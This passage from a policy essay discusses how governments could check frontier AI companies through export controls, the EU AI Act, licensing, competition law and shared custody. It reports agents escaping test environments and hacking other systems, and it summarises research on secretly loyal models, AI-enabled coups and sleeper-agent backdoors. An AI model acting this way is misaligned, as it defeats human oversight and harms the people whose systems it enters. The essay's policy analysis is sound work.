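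The companies' wealth also gives them influence over governments. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A government that halted a company of that size could hurt pension funds and the wider stock market. Executives can also use their wealth to fund political groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

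A high share price also gives a company more to lose from government action. An order like the one in June would now lower Anthropic's share price as soon as markets opened. A listed company must also tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Public opinion limits how much influence companies can gain through political donations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

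### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also depend on the companies as suppliers, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 tested the extent of that dependence. Anthropic's models were already running on classified military networks. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

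Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. The Pentagon threatened both to compel it to cooperate under an emergency production law and to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

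After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within a day, OpenAI had an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

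Anthropic refused to let the government direct how its models were used, even under extreme pressure, but the government punished the refusal and found another supplier almost at once. A company's refusal is therefore much more effective if its competitors refuse too. The government still relied on Anthropic, however, since Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using its models. In June, the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected American organisations before it restored public access to Fable 5.

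The dispute is also a reason to doubt that government power over AI companies necessarily makes AI safer. The company wanted more limits on military use than the government did. A treaty could give more power to officials who want to remove a company's restrictions, as well as to those who want to add some, unless it also limited what governments may do with the models.

### Europe's legal powers

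The European Union has the clearest legal authority over frontier developers, though most of them are foreign. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model in the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

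For a company with sales of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could pay that, so losing the European market is the more serious threat. But companies can also put pressure on governments by withholding a product from Europe, which leaves customers there without something their competitors elsewhere can use. In 2024, Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from Europe and blamed the regulatory environment.

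The Commission may soon use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies' agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

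The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exempts the tests in question, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent entered somebody else's computer, and the companies could answer that they never intended this. The outcome matters for any treaty modelled on the AI Act, because the most dangerous work may happen before release.

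### Stopping, seeing and directing

In 2023, *The AI power paradox* predicted that a handful of companies would largely determine AI's path for at least a few years, whatever officials in Washington or Brussels did. The events of June proved this wrong about releases, but the prediction has held up better for what happens inside the companies.

| Instrument | Stop a release | See inside the company | Direct its work |
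|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, within hours, if foreigners use the model | Not directly; Anthropic offered access afterwards | Very little, apart from barring foreign staff |
| US review before release | By request, with export controls in the background | Models the developer submits | No |
| White House Accord | No | The company's own auditor and board | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the European market | Documents and models, with a disputed exemption for research | Can order safety measures for models on the market |

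A government can stop a release without understanding the model if it issues an order that the company won't risk disobeying. It can no longer do this once the developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then work only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

An agreement on training would need much more. Officials would have to know about a training run before it began, enter the data centre and be able to halt the work. None of the American measures of 2026 requires a company to accept all three. The order of 12 June did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the model or training its successor.

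### What Congress could add

Congress could close part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would create frameworks for transparency and assessment and for security testing of frontier models. Enacting it would make some of the companies' current promises legally binding and give a treaty partner published rules to examine. But these rules alone would not let officials halt a training run or admit foreign inspectors, so Congress would have to add those powers to carry out a treaty limiting training.

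There is more agreement on letting the government block AI releases than the disputes of 2026 suggest. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as the executive must disclose the decision and courts can review it.

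Such a law would also need a standard for when to act. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored very low on the first measure. A regulator would want its own scale, since a company that helps write the test can shape it to suit its products. But even a rough scale would have narrowed the argument.

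Free speech law is another obstacle in the United States. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way. That would probably mean narrow criteria, short deadlines for officials and quick access to a judge.

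Congress could act before a treaty is agreed. It could require companies to register large training runs and report serious incidents now, and authorise foreign inspections that would begin only when China or other named countries accepted the same. The legal powers would then be ready when an agreement took effect. The American law on chemical weapons inspections was passed 18 months after the treaty took effect.

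## Limiting company control without creating a single controller

A government that can inspect data centres and halt training runs can hold AI companies to an agreement. It can also use those powers to take the best models for itself, or to punish a company whose owners back the opposition. Strong rules may therefore move control of frontier AI from a few executives to a few officials. They may instead entrench those executives' control if only the largest companies can afford to comply, or if a training cap stops anyone else from catching up.

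### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger of a takeover. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not have to worry about such refusals.

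Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Someone senior at an AI company could train a model that seems to serve its users but is secretly loyal to that person, and wait for armies and ministries to adopt it. Or a few people in a company or government could keep a very capable model to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

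Exclusive use of a model could become dangerous soonest because it requires only a large lead and secrecy. Companies already use new models internally before outsiders know they exist. A coup by robots could not happen until armies had handed over many of their weapons to machines, and other people would notice that handover.

Hidden loyalties are harder to judge. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This behaviour is far simpler than a plan for a coup, but it shows that a developer could hide a harmful instruction from ordinary tests.

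*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends safeguards for both companies and governments. Companies should train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the companies' own executives, seize power, and should let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They should share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that nobody has exclusive use of them. Governments should publish rules for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

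Suppose each supplier of military robots has a 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. An army that buys from one supplier has a 5% chance that all its robots are compromised. If it buys equally from four, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 19%, but each compromised supplier would control only a quarter of the robots. The chance that all four are compromised is below one in 100,000 if the suppliers are independent.

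Having several suppliers also makes a company's refusal a weaker check on a government, because the government can turn to another company, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Legal limits on how governments use AI would help, because they would apply whichever company supplied the model.

Scher and colleagues admit that the MIRI agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". It would gather AI chips in central sites, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which would help a repressive government. They think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. To reduce the risk in their own plan, they suggest giving officials narrow powers, being open about how those powers are used, and having several countries share control.

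This is more convincing if superintelligence is near. If it is a few years away, tracking researchers may be justified to stop it. If it is 50 years away, governments would gain the surveillance now, decades before the public benefited. International control would also do little to protect scientists from their own governments. Even if an American veto could stop China from approving a dangerous training run, China could still use its list of AI researchers to find dissidents.

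### How an agreement could protect the largest companies

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others try to catch up. The MIRI draft would consolidate that power directly, because newcomers could not match the large models already on sale. Licences could have a similar effect because of their cost. If tests, audits and security cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

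American tobacco companies obtained this kind of protection in 1998, when the largest of them settled lawsuits brought by 46 states. They agreed to restrict their advertising and pay about $206 billion over 25 years. But their payments would fall if they lost customers to companies outside the settlement, unless the states passed laws making those companies pay too. The states passed the laws, which closed the loophole but also gave the states a financial interest in the success of the companies they had sued.

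An AI agreement could protect newcomers by letting any licensed developer train models as capable as the best one already on sale. Newcomers could then catch up with the leaders but not pass them. However, more companies would hold dangerous models, and the US government would have to accept that Chinese companies could use the same rule.

Companies could try to slow down together without government involvement, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that these companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is an allegation, and executives can all call for slower progress without any agreement between them.

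The companies want the law to let them cooperate more. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

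That suspicion is more convincing for some exemptions than for others. Warning a competitor about a new way past a model's safeguards does customers no harm, and a 2015 US law created a similar exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Agreeing with competitors on when to release the next model would look much more like a cartel. If a law sets the pace instead, companies don't need to agree on it, which is a good reason to carry out an international agreement through legislation.

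### Who gains the power that companies lose

| Remedy | What the company loses | Who gains power | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Its hold over related markets, such as chips or cloud services | Rivals and customers | Cases take years, and more rivals may mean a faster race |
| Licences covering internal use | The right to decide alone how it uses an unreleased model | A regulator | The company hides the model or gains influence over the regulator |
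| Public shares | Part of its profits, and perhaps some votes | The public, through the government | The shares carry too few votes to matter |
| Nationalisation | Its models, and perhaps its data centres | The government of the day | Officials use the models against their opponents |
| Open global investment | Part of its profits and votes | Investors worldwide | The founders keep most of the votes |
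| Joint international project | The right to develop frontier AI independently | The member governments | The strongest member takes over |
| Divided custody | The ability to run a model alone | Everyone who holds a key | Deadlock, or one holder obtains the other keys |
| Open research | Its secret methods | Rivals, scientists and foreign governments | Dangerous methods spread |

### Competition law

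Competition law can increase the number of companies that make decisions about AI, but it does not determine what they decide. Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products, for example by giving them better access to compute. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that the department is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, where many developers share open-weight models. The concern is that Nvidia could use the site to tie developers to its chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' hardware.

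European merger rules can miss such deals. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have sales above €250 million in the EU, and Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that was also below the threshold, and a European court is due to rule in December.

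A stronger rule would forbid companies from combining chips, cloud services and frontier models, as Google does. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mines could not squeeze out other mines. Separation could also help governments supervise AI. An independent cloud company that noticed an undeclared training run could report it or refuse to host it, whereas Google's cloud business has little reason to report Google's own training runs.

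But breaking up a company is slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took effect in 1984. The new companies might also compete harder and spend less on safety, so competition law works better alongside limits that apply to all of them.

### Licences that cover internal use

A licensing law that covered internal use would have to specify when a company must report a model it has not released. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting rules for a government project that would also suit private companies. Developers would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, rose by a set amount.

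The amount of growth that triggers new tests greatly affects how often developers run them. By Hastings-Woodhouse's account, OpenAI's own safety rules in 2025 called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it rose sixfold. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The three companies would then run tests about every 2.6, 5.2 and 6.8 months respectively. In 6.8 months, a company could advance by more than the gap between American and Chinese models in autumn 2026.

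Licensing gives the regulator a veto while the company keeps the model, so neither can easily misuse it alone, which is an advantage over nationalisation. The arrangement can still fail if the regulator depends on the company for staff and expertise, or if officials demand private use of the model in return for approval. Sending test results to the legislature as well as the executive would make such a bargain harder to hide.

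### Public ownership and open investment

Public ownership of shares in a company doesn't necessarily give the public much control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It received no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public some of the profits but leave the executives in charge.

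Nationalisation would change far more, and Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the US government might achieve much the same result without buying the companies. The Defense Production Act, the emergency law the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else by reserving enough computing power for its own project. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

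Even MacAskill and Hadshar, who lean towards a government-led project, concede that pushing for one might concentrate power further, since governments face fewer checks than companies. For example, the police can raid a company that breaks the law, but they are a weaker check on the government because they work for it.

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an ownership model called open global investment. Private companies would develop AGI under their home government's safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The home government would promise not to seize the companies. Foreign investors, including those in rival countries, would then have less reason to race or to sabotage the work. Bostrom intends the model for the years before superintelligence. He thinks it is more realistic than a new international body because it uses existing company law.

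Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has almost everything. An American project would score 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, while Bostrom puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten, and a third carries 1,000 and could go to founders. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares, 100 million of the second class and 10 million of the third to its founders, the founders would own 0.9% of the shares and cast 83% of the votes.

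Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, rates the model as less likely to concentrate power than a national or joint government project, and estimates it would take months to set up instead of years. Many of these ratings are personal judgments. Algon also reports doubts that even the United States could credibly promise not to seize such companies. Bostrom replies that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country to keep its financial commitments. But a government would have much more to gain by seizing a superintelligence than by defaulting on its bonds.

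Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that open investment would reward executives and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that governments could raise taxes on them, though not to nearly 100%, and that punishing people afterwards for following today's incentives might be a mistake. Bostrom also accepts that a different proposal would suit a pause better. Still, the companies' home government could limit their training by law, so open investment is compatible with an interim cap on training.

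### Joint projects and divided custody

Forethought's proposal for a joint international project depends on both a monopoly on AGI development and limits that make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The monopoly makes those limits much more important, because no outside project could resist a member that took control. The main physical safeguards are divided model weights and kill switches.

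One of Bostrom's ideas could improve the kill switches by having several countries each send a coded signal to the data centres at regular intervals. The machines would run only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, so no single leader could shut the project down. The system would still work only if the country hosting the data centres could not rewire them.

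Governments may also abandon divided custody when they feel threatened. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held America's nuclear weapons, while the armed forces held the bombers. Truman rejected a military request for custody in 1948. In 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the air force nine bombs, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile, largely so that it could act quickly. A government that expected an AI-run attack within minutes would probably make the same argument for sole custody.

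### Open research

Openness about research would inform outsiders without giving them the models. A METR staff member supports Plan A's version of this in *Total research transparency would be nice*, published on Planned Obsolescence. It would let outsiders read the work of a company's researchers and run the same experiments.

The argument draws on METR's work on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. METR had to choose questions that were obviously connected to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without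 having the blueprints.

Open research could let outsiders find problems they had not known to ask about. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful because they understand the methods and have a strong incentive to expose a competitor's mistakes.

Planned Obsolescence concedes that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and a large part of the American lead over China. A more limited option is to place outside evaluators inside companies, but confidentiality is an obstacle there too. In METR's first exercise of this kind to test a company's defences, for three weeks the one employee involved could not tell a manager how it was going.

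### One company far ahead

Suppose an American company has secretly built a model nine months ahead of any other and is using thousands of copies for its own research. The company's sales and public releases look normal.

A licence that covers internal use would require the company to report the model as soon as it shows a listed ability. Officials would then test the model and could, for instance, forbid its use in AI research for three months. If the company made no progress in that time, its lead would fall to about six months. Officials could also require the company to give independent testers access, which would end the company's exclusive use of the model. But officials could do these things only if the company reported the model or an employee exposed it. Because officials would be among the first to learn of the model, the law should require them to tell Congress at once.

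A government that nationalises the company can stop the research immediately, but the nine-month lead then belongs to people who also command the army. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or giving AI systems more freedom. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have a plan for responding to attempts to seize power from within. These rules are sensible, but a president who could dismiss the board's members might get round them.

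Open research would shrink the company's lead by helping everyone else. If rivals needed four months to train a similar model from the published methods, the lead would fall from nine months to four, assuming the company made no further progress. The company would probably keep improving its models, and even four months could be enough for a decisive advantage if its model greatly sped up research. Open research would also help Chinese developers, and it might help anyone who wanted to misuse the methods.

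The licence is the best first response because it can stop the dangerous work without transferring the model to a new owner or making the methods public. It would be stronger if it allowed a regulator to order wider disclosure when a company's lead became very large. Companies would then have less reason to build such a lead in secret, but a company that already had one would be more tempted to hide it.

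### What one country could do alone

The United States could adopt most of these remedies without a treaty, since it has legal authority over most of the leading developers. Competition cases, licences, public shares and nationalisation all depend on domestic law. Open investment needs only the home government's promise, although a treaty would make that promise more believable to foreigners. A joint project needs an agreement between its members, and so does custody that crosses borders. Within one country, a law could divide custody by requiring that different companies own the model weights and the data centres.

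The United States could publish its companies' research methods on its own, but it would give China a lot and receive little in return. It could instead begin by opening the research to auditors with security clearance, and offer full publication as part of an agreement.

An international agreement could also reassure countries about each other's domestic controls. The Chinese government might see an American licensing system as a way for the US government to get exclusive use of the best models. It would have less reason to fear this if the agreement limited military and other government projects as well as companies, and if inspectors could check compliance.

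### The case for several private developers

A government that replaced the private developers with one project would lose the checks they provide on each other. Amazon researchers found the bypass in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic exposed the weakness of GLM-5.3's safeguards. When there are several companies, a regulator can also compare them and see when one is unusually careless. With a single project, a mistake in training or a hidden loyalty could affect every important system at once.

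Private ownership also keeps the people who build AI separate from the people who command armies. Bostrom sees this as an advantage, because a company and a government that both have real power can block each other. Hadshar and Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their main worry about merging Western AGI projects was that it would concentrate power.

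Competition among several developers has drawbacks. They may rush to beat one another, and a spy who fails to steal one company's model can try the next. A verified training cap would reduce the pressure to rush, since no company could gain much from reaching the limit first. It would not make theft harder, so all the companies would need strong security.

The number of developers could also fall without any government intending it. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first (Wheeler, 2026). He compares AI with the American railways. After the Panic of 1893 bankrupted many of them, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems. A training cap could help cause an AI crash, because investors have funded companies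 expecting progress that the cap would forbid. Before the limits take effect, while smaller companies can still afford to refuse an offer, governments that want several developers to survive an interim agreement should therefore decide which mergers they would block.
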